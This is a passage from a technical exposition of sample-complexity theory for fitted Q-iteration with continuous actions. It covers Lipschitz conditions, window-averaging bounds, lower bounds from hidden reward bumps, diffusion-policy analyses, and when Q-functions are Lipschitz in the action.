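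The outer power also applies to the approximation errors, which more data can't reduce. An approximation error of 0.001 becomes 0.03 with one motor and 0.37 with six, before multiplication by $C$. A critic class can therefore fit the targets well by the usual standards of regression and still give a weak bound. Lowering the Lipschitz constant makes peaks smaller, but it can easily increase $E_1$ enough to make the bound worse overall.

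*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* points out two further limits. The theorem requires the final policy to be exactly greedy, so someone still has to find the best action in every state. The rate also breaks down when the number of action components grows with the data. An engineer might describe a torque profile over the next half second by a list of $d$ coefficients and lengthen the list as more data arrive. If $d$ grows like $c\log N$, the factor $N^{-1/(4(d+1))}$ tends to $e^{-1/(4c)}$ instead of zero, which is about 0.78 for $c=1$. The 2007 bound is no help there, but a different analysis could still succeed.

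### Other ways to rule out narrow peaks

A class can exclude narrow peaks without a limit on slopes. If the residual is a straight line in the torque on the range from −1 to 1, its largest value is at most twice its root-mean-square value, whatever its slope. Similarly, if a critic is linear in a fixed set of well-behaved features, its worst error over actions is at most a fixed multiple of its average error, a property Haußmann and colleagues call a norm equivalence. Wide neural networks generally don't have a useful version of this property, because they can form a narrow peak almost anywhere.

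*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* replaces the Lipschitz argument with a condition on which errors can be detected from the data. In its main example, an action is a curve with infinitely many components, and the error is linear in the action. In the data, component $j$ has size about $j^{-9/4}$. The policies choose smoother curves, but their component $j$ can still be as large as about $j^{-2}$. For an error that involves only component $j$, the ratio of the policy's error to the error on the data grows without limit, like $j^{1/4}$. But the policy's error is at most a constant times the data error to the power 8/9, so it still goes to zero when the data error does. A Lipschitz condition would not help here, because it only transfers accuracy to nearby actions, and every curve the policies choose lies at least a fixed distance from all the curves in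 the data.

### Taking a maximum can make a simple class unlearnable

Antos and colleagues need the shared constant again because the targets in round $k+1$ contain $\max_bQ_k(s',b)$, and the algorithm chose $Q_k$ using the same data. The regression therefore has to work for every function that the previous round could have produced. If those functions can be arbitrarily complicated, no amount of data is enough. They illustrate this with a target that is a square wave in one input, jumping between −1 and 1 over $2^M$ cycles, where $M$ is random and larger than the number of samples. Even a learner who knows the formula can't predict the sign at a new point.

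The usual measure of complexity here is the pseudo-dimension. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that the functions in the class produce every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. A class with finite pseudo-dimension can be learned by regression. Even if the critics have a small pseudo-dimension, their maxima over actions may not.

They need not, as the following counterexample from the 2007 paper shows. Let the states and the actions both be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. List all finite sets of states as $S_1,S_2,S_3,\dots$ and define

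$$Q_i(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } a=i \text{ and } s\in S_i,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At any pair $(s,a)$, only the function $Q_a$ can be nonzero. To produce all four patterns at two pairs, the class would need one function above both thresholds and another above only the first. Both would have to be $Q_a$, where $a$ is the action in the first pair, so they could not differ at the second. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 1, the smallest value for a class with more than one function.

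The maximum of $Q_i$ over actions equals 1 on $S_i$ and 0 elsewhere. Every finite set of states appears in the list, so these maxima can produce any pattern of zeros and ones on any number of states. A learner that has seen the values on some states therefore has no information about the value on a new one. The actions had made the functions $Q_i$ easy to distinguish, and taking the maximum removes the dependence on the action.

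These functions are uniformly Lipschitz in the action with constant 1, because different actions are at least 1 apart and the values are 0 or 1. The problem is that the action set is unbounded. Suppose we place action $i$ at the point $1/i$, so that all actions lie between 0 and 1. Action $i$ is then $1/(i(i+1))$ from its nearest neighbour. If all functions share a Lipschitz constant $L$ and each is zero at the others' actions, the peak of $Q_i$ is at most $L/(i(i+1))$. With $L=10$, only the first nine functions can reach a height of 0.1, and at that resolution the class of maxima is small again.

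### A grid of actions or a set of policies

In general, this repair uses a grid. Suppose every action is within a distance $\delta$ of some grid point. If all candidates share the Lipschitz constant $L$, replacing the maximum over all actions with the maximum over the grid changes the result by at most $L\delta$ for every candidate and state. If the grid has $m$ points, the new maximum on $N$ states depends only on the candidate's values at $mN$ pairs of state and action, and a class of finite pseudo-dimension can produce only a limited number of distinguishable patterns on that many pairs. Without the shared constant, no single grid works for all candidates, and without a closed and bounded action set, there may be no finite grid.

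The grid becomes very large when there are several motors. Suppose each torque runs from −1 to 1, $L$ is 10 in the 1-norm, and the allowed error is 0.1, so $\delta$ is 0.01. One motor needs 100 grid points. Six motors need 600 points each, because the distances add up over the components, so the grid has $600^6$ points, about $4.7\times10^{16}$. The complexity of the maxima grows only with the logarithm of $m$, so a large grid need not make the statistical bound useless. But computing each regression target requires a search over all the points. Antos and colleagues reject a uniform grid for this reason, noting that even two values per motor give $2^d$ combinations for $d$ motors.

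They also consider making the candidate functions uniformly Lipschitz in the state. The maximum over actions is then Lipschitz in the state too, and classical results bound the complexity of such functions. They don't pursue this option because it offers little fine control over the complexity.

Their own solution is to search over a set of policies $\Pi$. In each round, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest total predicted value on the observed states,

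$$\hat\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_t Q_k(s_t,\pi(s_t)),$$

and uses $Q_k(s_{t+1},\hat\pi_k(s_{t+1}))$ in place of the maximum. For example, $\Pi$ could contain all rules that set the torque to $\theta_1$ times the angle plus $\theta_2$ times the speed. The search then has two parameters, however many torques the motor can produce. In the counterexample, a set of simple policies couldn't pick out a separate action for each function as freely as the maximum does. The restriction also makes the chosen action in one state depend on the data from other states, which protects against overfitting. Assumption A5 then turns any shortfall of the chosen policy into a bounded error in the next target.

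The shared Lipschitz constant reappears in the proof, which has to count how many different functions $Q(\cdot,\pi(\cdot))$ there are at a given accuracy. Take two policies whose actions differ by at most $\varepsilon/(2L_A)$, and two candidates whose values differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Changing the policy first and the candidate second changes the value by at most

$$L_A\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2L_A}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

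With a Lipschitz constant, finite lists of representative policies and representative candidates give a finite list of representatives for their combinations. Without one, two nearly identical policies could have very different values, so a policy on the list might not represent the policies close to it.

A large $L_A$ weakens the result much less here than in the pyramid lemma. The number of representatives grows like a power of $L_A+1$, and the error bound depends on the logarithm of that number. If $L_A$ rises from 10 to 65,536, the logarithm of $L_A+1$ rises from 2.4 to 11.1, while the pyramid limit for one motor rises about 80-fold. A crude weight-norm bound on $L_A$ can therefore be good enough for a theorem that uses the constant only for counting. Policy search over a restricted set is still in use. For example, *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*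 adds a penalty that favours smooth policies.

### When the network generates the action

In recent work on diffusion policies, the Lipschitz condition applies to the drift $f$, the network that steers a random starting point to the final action over a time $T$:

$$da = f(t,a,s)\,dt+\sigma\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion (continuous random noise) and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Vu and colleagues require the drift to be Lipschitz in $a$ with one constant $K$ for all times and states.

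The first reason is to guarantee that the process produces an action, and only one for a given starting point and noise. Without noise, a drift of $a^2$ moves a point from 1 along the path $1/(1-t)$, which goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. A drift of $2\sqrt{|a|}$ gives the earlier equation with infinitely many solutions, so the starting point doesn't determine the action. A Lipschitz drift rules out both problems. If the strength of the noise doesn't depend on the action, we can subtract the accumulated noise from the path, leaving an ordinary differential equation with a Lipschitz right-hand side, which has exactly one solution.

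The second reason is that errors stay bounded. Run two copies of the process with the same noise from starting points a distance $\delta$ apart. The distance grows at a rate of at most $K$ times itself, so at the end it is at most $\delta e^{KT}$. Similarly, if a learned drift differs from the intended one by at most $\eta$ everywhere, the final actions differ by at most

$$\eta\,\frac{e^{KT}-1}{K}.$$

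With $K=5$, $T=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is about 0.3. With $K=10$ it is about 22, so the bound quickly stops being useful as $K$ grows.

But a small $K$ lets the noise keep the action farther from the best one. A drift that pulls toward a target with strength $K$ leaves a mean squared distance of roughly $d\Lambda/(2K)$, where $\Lambda$ bounds the variance that the noise adds per unit of time in any direction. With one motor and $\Lambda=1$, the typical distance is 0.22 for $K=10$ and 0.02 for $K=1000$. Vu and colleagues prove that no $K$-Lipschitz drift can make the squared distance smaller than order $1/K$ when the noise can't vanish. This is because the noise moves the action by about $1/\sqrt K$ in the last $1/K$ of time, and the drift is too slow to correct it.

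This guarantee assumes that the value falls at most quadratically near the best action, so the loss is also of order $1/K$. If the value instead falls linearly on both sides of the best action, forming a sharp peak, the loss is of order $1/\sqrt K$.

The number of representative drifts grows exponentially in $K$ because the error contains the factor $e^{KT}$, and this growth adds a statistical error of about $\sqrt{pK/n}$, where $p$ is the network size and $n$ the number of simulated trajectories. The best $K$ therefore grows with $n$. With $m$ state variables, the loss shrinks like $n^{-2/(m+6)}$ up to logarithms, or $n^{-1/5}$ for $m=4$.

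A drift that pushes paths apart can have the same Lipschitz constant as one that pulls them together. The drift $-Ka$ has constant $K$, but it shrinks the distance between two paths. If all drifts in the class pull paths together in this way, the statistical term no longer depends on $K$ and the rate improves to $n^{-2/(m+4)}$.

The action dimension doesn't appear in either exponent. The learner in this theorem can simulate every candidate policy with the same random numbers, so unlike fitted Q-iteration on a fixed dataset, it never has to estimate an action's value from nearby data.

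*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) studies several agents that share a reward, such as robot hands passing an object. Each agent has its own diffusion policy, which turns noise into an action in $H$ steps, each guided by a neural network called a score network. Training minimizes the network's squared error over noisy versions of real actions. The real actions are bounded but the Gaussian noise isn't, so the network's output could become huge at rare, extreme inputs. The theorem therefore assumes that the size of the output is at most $c_2(1+\|a\|)$, with the same constant $c_2$ for every network in the class.

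Zhang and colleagues argue that feedforward networks meet this growth condition because they are Lipschitz. A network $g$ with constant $L$ satisfies $\|g(a)\|\le\|g(0)\|+L\|a\|$. For a whole class, this requires bounds on the biases as well as the weights, since the biases affect $g(0)$. They give the same reason for transformers, but ordinary dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The growth condition can still hold, because an attention layer outputs a weighted average of linear functions of its inputs, and the norm of that average is at most the largest norm among its terms.

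The other assumptions are that the class contains the exact score function and that a limited number of representative networks can approximate all the others. Under these conditions, the squared total variation distance between the learned action distribution and the intended one is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2\log^6H}{H^2}+\frac{d\,e^{\frac34D_4}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions. $N$ is the number of sampled actions, and $D_4$ measures how far the sampling distribution is from the intended one. The first term is the error from using finitely many steps. Once $H$ is large, halving the distance takes about 16 times as many samples. The action dimension $d$ appears only as a factor, partly because the theorem assumes that the class contains the exact answer.

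The density ratio is finite here too, because each update moves probability gradually toward better actions and never puts all of it on a single one. The intended policy is the previous policy multiplied by $\exp(\eta Q/(1-\gamma))$ and rescaled to a total probability of one, where $\eta$ is a step size. If the estimated values in a state differ by at most 100 and $\eta=0.01(1-\gamma)$, the density ratio between the new policy and the old one is at most $e$, about 2.7.

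## How does the data needed grow with the action dimension?

Haußmann and colleagues avoid the infinite density ratio of a greedy policy by replacing its single torque with a small window of torques around it in the proof. The robot still takes the exact greedy action. A Lipschitz residual changes little within the window, so the replacement adds little error. The amount of data required still grows exponentially with the number of motors, though far more slowly than under the 2007 theorem. They also prove that no learner that can rely only on Lipschitz continuity can improve the exponent.

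### Averaging over a window

Fix a state, let $b$ be the greedy torque, and write $e(a)$ for the Bellman residual at torque $a$. If the residual is $L$-Lipschitz in the action, then $|e(b)|\le|e(a)|+L\sigma$ for every torque $a$ within $\sigma$ of $b$. The inequality still holds if we average the right-hand side over all these torques:

$$|e(b)|\le \operatorname*{average}_{|a-b|\le\sigma}|e(a)|+L\sigma.$$

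Suppose the torque range has length 1, the data cover it evenly, and the root-mean-square residual over the data is $\varepsilon$. The window covers at least a fraction $\sigma$ of the range, even when $b$ is at one end and half the window falls outside. The mean square residual inside the window is then at most $1/\sigma$ times its value over the whole range, which is $\varepsilon^2$. This finite factor is the density ratio between the window and the data.

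With $d$ action components, each with a range of length 1, and distances in the max norm, the window is a small cube that takes up at least $\sigma^d$ of the action set. The density ratio is at most $\sigma^{-d}$. An average never exceeds the root mean square, so

$$|e(b)|\le \varepsilon\,\sigma^{-d/2}+L\sigma.$$

Widening the window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With one motor, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a window of $\sigma=0.001$ gives a bound of 0.33 and a window of $\sigma=0.1$ gives 1.03. At $\sigma=0.01$ both terms are 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. In general the terms are equal at $\sigma=(\varepsilon/L)^{2/(d+2)}$, where

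$$|e(b)|\le 2\,L^{d/(d+2)}\,\varepsilon^{2/(d+2)}.$$

With six motors and the same $L$ and $\varepsilon$, the best window has $\sigma\approx0.18$ and the bound is about 3.6. To bring the bound back to 0.2, the root-mean-square residual would have to fall from 0.01 to $10^{-7}$.

The pyramid lemma gives about 0.3 for the case with one motor, or 0.45 if the peak is at an end of the range. It is weaker than the new bound because it uses the average absolute residual, which the regression only guarantees is at most $\varepsilon$. For a narrow peak, the average is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. For example, a triangle of height 0.1 and slope 10 has an average of 0.001 and a root mean square of 0.008. Using the root mean square directly excludes such peaks sooner. Haußmann and colleagues show that a pyramid of slope $L$ comes within a constant factor of the new bound, where the constant depends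 on $d$, so $\varepsilon$ and $L$ alone can't give a much better bound.

The full theorem applies this argument to all states at once, under two conditions on densities. First, the data distribution must give every region of states and actions at least a fixed fraction $c_\mu$ of its probability under the uniform distribution. Second, the starting distribution and every transition must give each region of states at most $D$ times its probability under the uniform distribution. The density ratio is then at most $D/(c_\mu\sigma^d)$.

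### From the network to the rate

How fast does $\varepsilon$ shrink with the number $n$ of transitions in one round of regression? Take a candidate at root-mean-square distance $r$ from the Bellman target. On average its squared loss exceeds the target's by $r^2$. The noise in the rewards and next states blurs this difference by only about $r/\sqrt n$, because noise matters to the comparison only where the two functions differ. The regression can therefore prefer the candidate to the target only if $r^2$ is at most about $r/\sqrt n$, which means that $r$ is at most about $1/\sqrt n$. The 2007 analysis in effect allowed every candidate as much noise as the worst one, about $1/\sqrt n$. That gives $r^2\lesssim1/\sqrt n$, or $r\lesssim n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 transitions and all constants set to 1, the two arguments give 0.01 and 0.1. (Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed and proved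 the sharper regression bound and the lower bound described below, and the authors verified both.)

This has to work for every candidate at once, so the proof again uses a finite list of representative networks. The length $M$ of the shortest list that represents the class at a given accuracy is the covering number, and controlling the noise for the whole list gives

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{n}}.$$

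A fine grid over the $p$ weights can serve as a list. With $m$ points along each weight, the grid has $M = m^p$ points, so $\log M = p\log m$. The proof needs a precision of order $1/n$, so $\log M$ is of order $p\log n$. How steeply the output depends on the weights affects only $m$, which appears inside the logarithm.

For a critic with 17 state variables, six motors, two hidden layers of 256 units and no biases, $p$ is 71,680. If every weight matrix has row sums of at most 2 in absolute value, the bound of Haußmann and colleagues on $\log M$ is about 1.5 million for $n=10^6$. With the constants in their theorem, their bound on the residual falls below the largest possible residual only after about 190 million transitions per round.

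Putting the pieces together, and leaving out the factors for the densities and for the range of the values, the expected loss of the final policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{L^d\,p\log n}{n}\right)^{1/(d+2)}.$$

The number of rounds only has to grow like $\log N/(1-\gamma)$, where $N$ is the total number of transitions, so for a fixed network the rate is $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ up to logarithmic factors.

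In the formula, the data requirement is proportional to the number of weights, however many motors there are, and also to $L^d$. As in the 2007 proof, $L$ is the network's own Lipschitz constant plus contributions from the rewards and transitions.

Doubling the cap on the row sums from 2 to 4 raises the weight-norm bound for the critic from 8 to 64. With inputs between −1 and 1, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on $\log M$ doesn't change. If the rewards and transitions together contribute about 21 to $L$, $L$ rises from 29 to 85. The guarantee then requires about three times as much data with one motor and about 650 times as much with six.

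A loose bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ increases the data requirement just as much. With six motors, overestimating $L$ tenfold multiplies the requirement by a million. For the earlier class with a weight-norm bound of 393,216, the factor $L^6$ is about $4\times10^{33}$. But the algorithm uses neither $\sigma$ nor $L$, so a loose estimate weakens the guarantee without making the learned policy worse.

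The rate also assumes that the class contains every Bellman target. Otherwise, the approximation error becomes part of $\varepsilon$ and is raised to the same power. With $L=1$, an approximation error of 0.001 becomes about 0.01 for one motor and 0.18 for six, before constants.

### What halving the error costs

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound is more useful for showing growth than for its numerical value. If the error shrinks like $N^{-q}$, halving the error takes $2^{1/q}$ times as much data. The middle row of the table combines the pyramid lemma with the sharper regression bound to show how much each improvement contributes.

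| Analysis | Error shrinks like | Data to halve it, $d=1$ | Data to halve it, $d=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antos and colleagues, 2007 | $N^{-1/(4(d+1))}$ | 256 times | about 268 million times |
| Pyramid lemma, sharper regression bound | $N^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ | 16 times | 16,384 times |
| Haußmann and colleagues, 2026 | $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ | 8 times | 256 times |

A factor of 256 is still a lot. Reducing the error to a quarter with six motors takes 65,536 times as much data.

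The exponent in the middle row also appears in *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020). The paper's proof divides each action range into bins of width $\delta$, for analysis only, and gives a bound of order $\sqrt d\,T^{-1/(2d+2)}$ plus a fixed error, where $T$ measures the amount of learning. The exponent comes from balancing an error of $\delta$ from the bins against a statistical error of $\delta^{-d}/\sqrt T$. In the window argument, the statistical error is $\delta^{-d/2}/\sqrt T$ because the number of cells is under the square root.

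The paper assumes that every function in its class is Lipschitz in the action and gives the fully connected ReLU network as an example. Here too, the functions share a Lipschitz constant only if the weights are bounded.

When a method also assumes smoothness in the state, the data it needs grows with the state dimension too. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, study a learner that estimates the transitions by averaging over nearby states and actions. With 17 state variables and six motors, their bound on the average loss per episode shrinks like $K^{-1/41}$ after $K$ episodes. The bound they list for an older method, which divides the state-action space adaptively, shrinks like $K^{-1/25}$. Halving the bound takes about two trillion times as many episodes for the averaging learner and 34 million times as many for the older method.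 Haußmann and colleagues keep the state dimension out of the exponent by assuming bounded transition densities and a function class that contains the targets. The state still matters, because a class that rich may need a very large $p$.

### A bump of reward at an unknown action

Haußmann and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the exponent, using the systems with a hidden bump of reward mentioned earlier. Each system has a single state, and every action gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is one half, except on a bump of radius $\sigma$ and slope $L$, where it rises to a peak of $\tfrac12+L\sigma$. The bump could be in any of about $\sigma^{-d}$ separate places.

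To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+x$ takes about $1/x^2$ flips. The learner has to do this in each place, so it needs about

$$\sigma^{-d}\cdot\frac{1}{(L\sigma)^2}=\frac{1}{L^2\sigma^{d+2}}$$

trials. With $N$ trials it will therefore tend to miss bumps of radius $(L^2N)^{-1/(d+2)}$. Missing one costs $L\sigma$ at every step, which adds up to a loss of order $L^{d/(d+2)}N^{-1/(d+2)}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $N$ and $L$ are the same as in the upper bound.

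Suppose each action component runs from 0 to 1, with $L=1$ and $\sigma=1/16$. The bump then has 8 possible places with one motor and 262,144 with six. The proof implies that any learner needs at least 216 trials with one motor, and about 12.6 million with six, to have an even chance of finding the bump, even if it chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far. In simulations with one and two action components, the number of samples needed for the regression step of fitted Q-iteration grew like $\sigma^{-(d+2)}$, with an extra logarithmic factor.

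The lower bound is for the worst system in a family. Its construction uses a function class that has one function for each possible place and must grow with $N$. It is an open question whether any fixed class, such as one network architecture with bounded weights, forces the same exponent. The upper and lower bounds also differ in how they depend on $1/(1-\gamma)$.

A bandit is a decision problem with one state, and it is continuum-armed if its actions form a continuum. The hidden bump comes from the literature on these problems, as Haußmann and colleagues recount. Robert Kleinberg proved a lower bound for one-dimensional actions in 2004 with a nested family of bumps, and he, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Eli Upfal extended the idea to general metric spaces in 2008. Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos, Gilles Stoltz and Csaba Szepesvári used a tent whose height equals its radius in 2011. These papers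 study regret, the total reward that a learner gives up while it learns. Regret grows like $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ over $T$ trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks like $T^{-1/(d+2)}$.

A simple bandit strategy shows why the rates agree. It places a grid with spacing $\delta$ on the actions and tries every grid point equally often. Each of the $\delta^{-d}$ points gets $T\delta^d$ trials, so the error in its estimated reward is about $\delta^{-d/2}/\sqrt T$. The best action may lie between grid points, which adds another $L\delta$ of error. These two errors are the two terms of the window argument, with $\delta$ in place of $\sigma$.

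### No smoothness, no guarantee

Without a Lipschitz constant, a bump of a given height can be arbitrarily narrow. Suppose the height is ¼ and the bump is in one of a billion disjoint intervals of the torque range, chosen at random. The learner's data don't show the bump until it tries a torque inside that interval, and a million trials have at most a 0.1% chance of including one, however the learner chooses them. The learner will almost certainly end up with a policy that loses ¼ per step, or 25 in total for $\gamma=0.99$. With more data, the same problem occurs for a narrower bump, so no finite amount of data is enough for all such systems.

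All these bumps are ReLU networks with three hidden units:

$$\frac{1}{4w}\Big[\max(0,a-b+w)-2\max(0,a-b)+\max(0,a-b-w)\Big].$$

This function peaks at $a=b$ with height ¼ and is zero beyond distance $w$. Each such network has ten parameters and is Lipschitz with constant $1/(4w)$. A class of Lipschitz functions with few weights can therefore still be impossible to learn from any fixed amount of data. If the functions share a Lipschitz constant of 5, the half-width $w$ must be at least 0.05. A torque range of length 1 then has room for only ten disjoint bumps, and the learner can check them all.

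### Ways to pay less

If the residual has Lipschitz gradients in the action, the window can be wider for the same error. The average of a straight line over a symmetric window equals its value at the centre, so only the curvature of the residual causes an error. If the slope changes by at most $G$ per unit of action, the error is at most $G\sigma^2/2$ instead of $L\sigma$. A symmetric window doesn't fit at the edge of the action set, so Haußmann and colleagues extrapolate from two windows inside the set, one centred twice as far from the edge as the other. For a straight line, twice the average over the nearer window minus the average over the farther one gives the exact value at the edge.

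Balancing $\varepsilon\sigma^{-d/2}$ against a term of order $\sigma^2$ gives a rate of $N^{-2/(d+4)}$. Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as much data with one motor and 32 times as much with six. A matching lower bound, constructed from smooth bumps, shows that this exponent is also the best possible.

ReLU networks aren't smooth enough for the error to shrink like $\sigma^2$. If the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a crease $a=b$, any straight line through that point misses the function by at least $\sigma/2$ somewhere within $\sigma$ of $b$, so the error shrinks like $\sigma$. The residual is the network minus its target, and subtracting a smooth target doesn't remove the crease. A wide network with only tiny creases may look smooth at scale $\sigma$, but bounds on the weight norms don't guarantee this. The argument therefore gives only the Lipschitz rate for ReLU critics, even if the system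 is smooth.

*Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReLU with a smooth activation function, the sigmoid, and penalizes high-order derivatives of the critic in the action. The policy draws each action with probability density proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the best actions. If the Q-function is strongly concave in the action (curved downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the exponent in the paper's bound on the loss approaches $1/(d+1)$ as the Q-function becomes smoother. In that limit, halving the error for six motors takes 128 times as much data. Lowering the temperature brings the policy closer to greedy, but it also concentrates the actions in a region with a volume of order $\tau^d$, where the data are correspondingly scarce.

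A norm equivalence, which suitable linear classes satisfy, removes the action dimension from the exponent. $\Lambda$ denotes the fixed multiple in this equivalence, measured on squared residuals. With this equivalence, the proof uses neither a window nor $L$, and the loss shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data regardless of the number of motors.

If the residuals are linear in the action and each of $d$ motors has a torque between −1 and 1, then $\Lambda=1+3d$, which is 4 for one motor and 19 for six. If the residuals are quadratic, as in linear systems with quadratic costs, $\Lambda$ is 9 for one motor and 184 for six. The bound on the loss contains $\sqrt\Lambda$, so going from one motor to six makes the bound about twice as large for linear residuals and four and a half times as large for quadratic ones.

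For a triangular bump of half-width $w$ on the same range, the ratio is $3/w$. A ReLU network can move the creases of such a bump closer together by changing only its biases. The bump then gets narrower and shorter while its slopes stay the same, and the ratio grows without limit as $w$ approaches zero. A class that can produce arbitrarily narrow bumps as residuals therefore has no finite $\Lambda$.

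The window argument and the norm equivalence both bound the loss by a multiple of the residual. Under stronger conditions, the loss can be proportional to the square of the residual. Suppose the value falls like $\tfrac\kappa2(a-a^*)^2$ around the best torque $a^*$. If the critic's slope is wrong by $\eta$, the greedy torque moves by $\eta/\kappa$ and the loss is $\eta^2/(2\kappa)$. With $\kappa=1$, a slope error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.005.

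Haußmann and colleagues report that Yaqi Duan and Martin Wainwright (2024) obtained such a quadratic bound for fitted Q-iteration with linear features. The bound requires stability of the Bellman operator and of the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. The loss shrinks like $1/n$, so doubling the data halves it. Systems with hidden bumps don't contradict this result, because their reward is flat almost everywhere.

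Choosing the data adaptively can also help. The $d$ in the bandit rates can be a near-optimality dimension, which measures how many small balls are needed to cover the actions that are almost as good as the best one. If the reward falls linearly on both sides of the best torque, the near-optimal torques fit into a few intervals at every scale, and this dimension is zero. A bandit algorithm that concentrates its trials on these torques can learn at a rate close to $T^{-1/2}$. This doesn't improve the bounds for fitted Q-iteration, because their analysis requires data from the whole action set.

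### What the data and the algorithm have to satisfy

The 2026 rates apply to an algorithm that differs in several ways from the ones engineers usually run. One difference is that it uses each transition in only one regression, in the round that collects it, whereas algorithms such as TD3 keep old transitions in a replay buffer and train on them many times. When a transition is reused, the noise in its reward has already influenced the critic that computes the new target. The target therefore can't be treated as fixed before the noise is drawn, and the regression argument fails.

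In a middle case, every round reuses one independent dataset. Haußmann and colleagues handle this case with an older argument that holds for all possible targets at once. The resulting residual bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, which halves the exponent of the final rate to $1/(2(d+2))$. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data with one motor and 65,536 times as much with six.

The data also need an exploration floor. A controller can provide one by taking a uniformly random action in, say, a tenth of steps and its greedy action plus noise in the rest. As long as random actions are worse than the best one, the controller loses reward at a constant rate while it collects data. If the floor shrinks over the rounds, the density ratio grows. It is an open question whether some schedule for the floor can preserve the guarantee while the reward loss shrinks during learning.

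The probability of sampling each region of states must also have a lower bound. One long trajectory doesn't provide this, because the past determines exactly which state the next transition starts from. Restarting a simulator from random states does. Using only every second transition also works, if a random action in the skipped step can lead to every region of states with enough probability. The upper bound $D$ on the transition densities excludes deterministic systems, which require a different argument and more data.

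Finally, the theorem requires the exact maximum of the critic over all actions, both in the regression targets and in the final policy. Computing it is infeasible with a ReLU critic and six motors, so algorithms such as TD3 train a second network to propose good actions instead. Errors in the maximization would add to the loss in every round, and the theorem doesn't account for them.

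## When is the true Q-function Lipschitz in the action?

A designer can give a class of ReLU networks any Lipschitz constant by capping the weights, but the rates above also need the rewards and the transitions to be Lipschitz in the action. Whether they are depends on the motors, the joints and the task, not on the network architecture. The physical system and the task also determine whether the cap does any harm. If the true Q-function has Lipschitz constant 50 in the action and every network in the class has at most 10, no network in the class equals the true function, however much data the learner collects.

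### Systems with noise

The Q-function of a policy $\pi$ splits into the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\int V^\pi(s')\,P(ds'\,|\,s,a).$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$ from state $s'$ on. Suppose that the system meets the two conditions of Antos and colleagues: in the action, rewards are Lipschitz with constant $L_r$, and transition probabilities with constant $L_P$. (The second condition is called Lipschitz continuity in total variation.) If values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the argument that bounded the Bellman target also applies here, and $Q^\pi$ is Lipschitz in the action with constant at most

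$$L_r+\gamma V_{\max}L_P.$$

With $L_r=1$, $L_P=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $V_{\max}=100$, the constant is 10.9.

The argument only requires $V^\pi$ to be bounded, so the policy may jump from one action to another between neighbouring states, and the system may be chaotic from the second step on. The bound also holds for the optimal Q-function. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) gives a similar bound for tasks that end after $H$ steps. Its constant is $2L_1H+L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the Lipschitz constants of the transitions and rewards, so it grows only linearly with $H$.

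Noise can make $L_P$ finite. If the next state is a continuous function of state and action plus noise with a continuous density, the transition probabilities change continuously in total variation, as *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) explains. Lipschitz continuity requires a slightly stronger condition. For one state variable and a noise density with a single peak, $L_P$ is the height of the peak times the rate at which the action moves the mean. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a peak of about $0.4/\sigma$. If a unit of action moves the next state by 1 and $\sigma=0.01$, then $L_P$ is about 40. With $V_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ as before, the bound on the Q-function's Lipschitz constant is about 3,950, and halving $\sigma$ doubles it.

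The type of noise also matters. A random kick of exactly $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ doesn't help, because two nearby actions then lead to two pairs of points that usually have no point in common. Noise in a joint's speed doesn't help either if the action still determines the joint's angle exactly, because the angle alone then distinguishes the two actions.

### Systems without noise

The noiseless arm in the earlier example has no finite $L_P$, because an exact angle can have probability one under one torque and zero under another, however close the two torques are. In any deterministic system that meets the total-variation condition, two actions closer together than $1/L_P$ must lead to exactly the same next state. If the torques form a continuous range, you can get from any torque to any other in steps shorter than $1/L_P$, so the torque can have no effect on the next state.

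*Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore states its assumption in the 1-Wasserstein, or transport, distance. Deterministic systems with Lipschitz dynamics satisfy this assumption. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the transport distance is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Between two certain outcomes, it is the distance between them. An arm that ends at an angle of 0.3 and one that ends at 0.3001 are thus 0.0001 apart, whereas the total-variation condition treats them as entirely different.

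The transport distance also equals the largest difference in average that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can show between the two distributions. Suppose the next-state distribution moves by at most $\kappa_A$ per unit of action and $V^\pi$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$ in the state. Then $Q^\pi$ has constant at most

$$L_r+\gamma\,\kappa_A L_V$$

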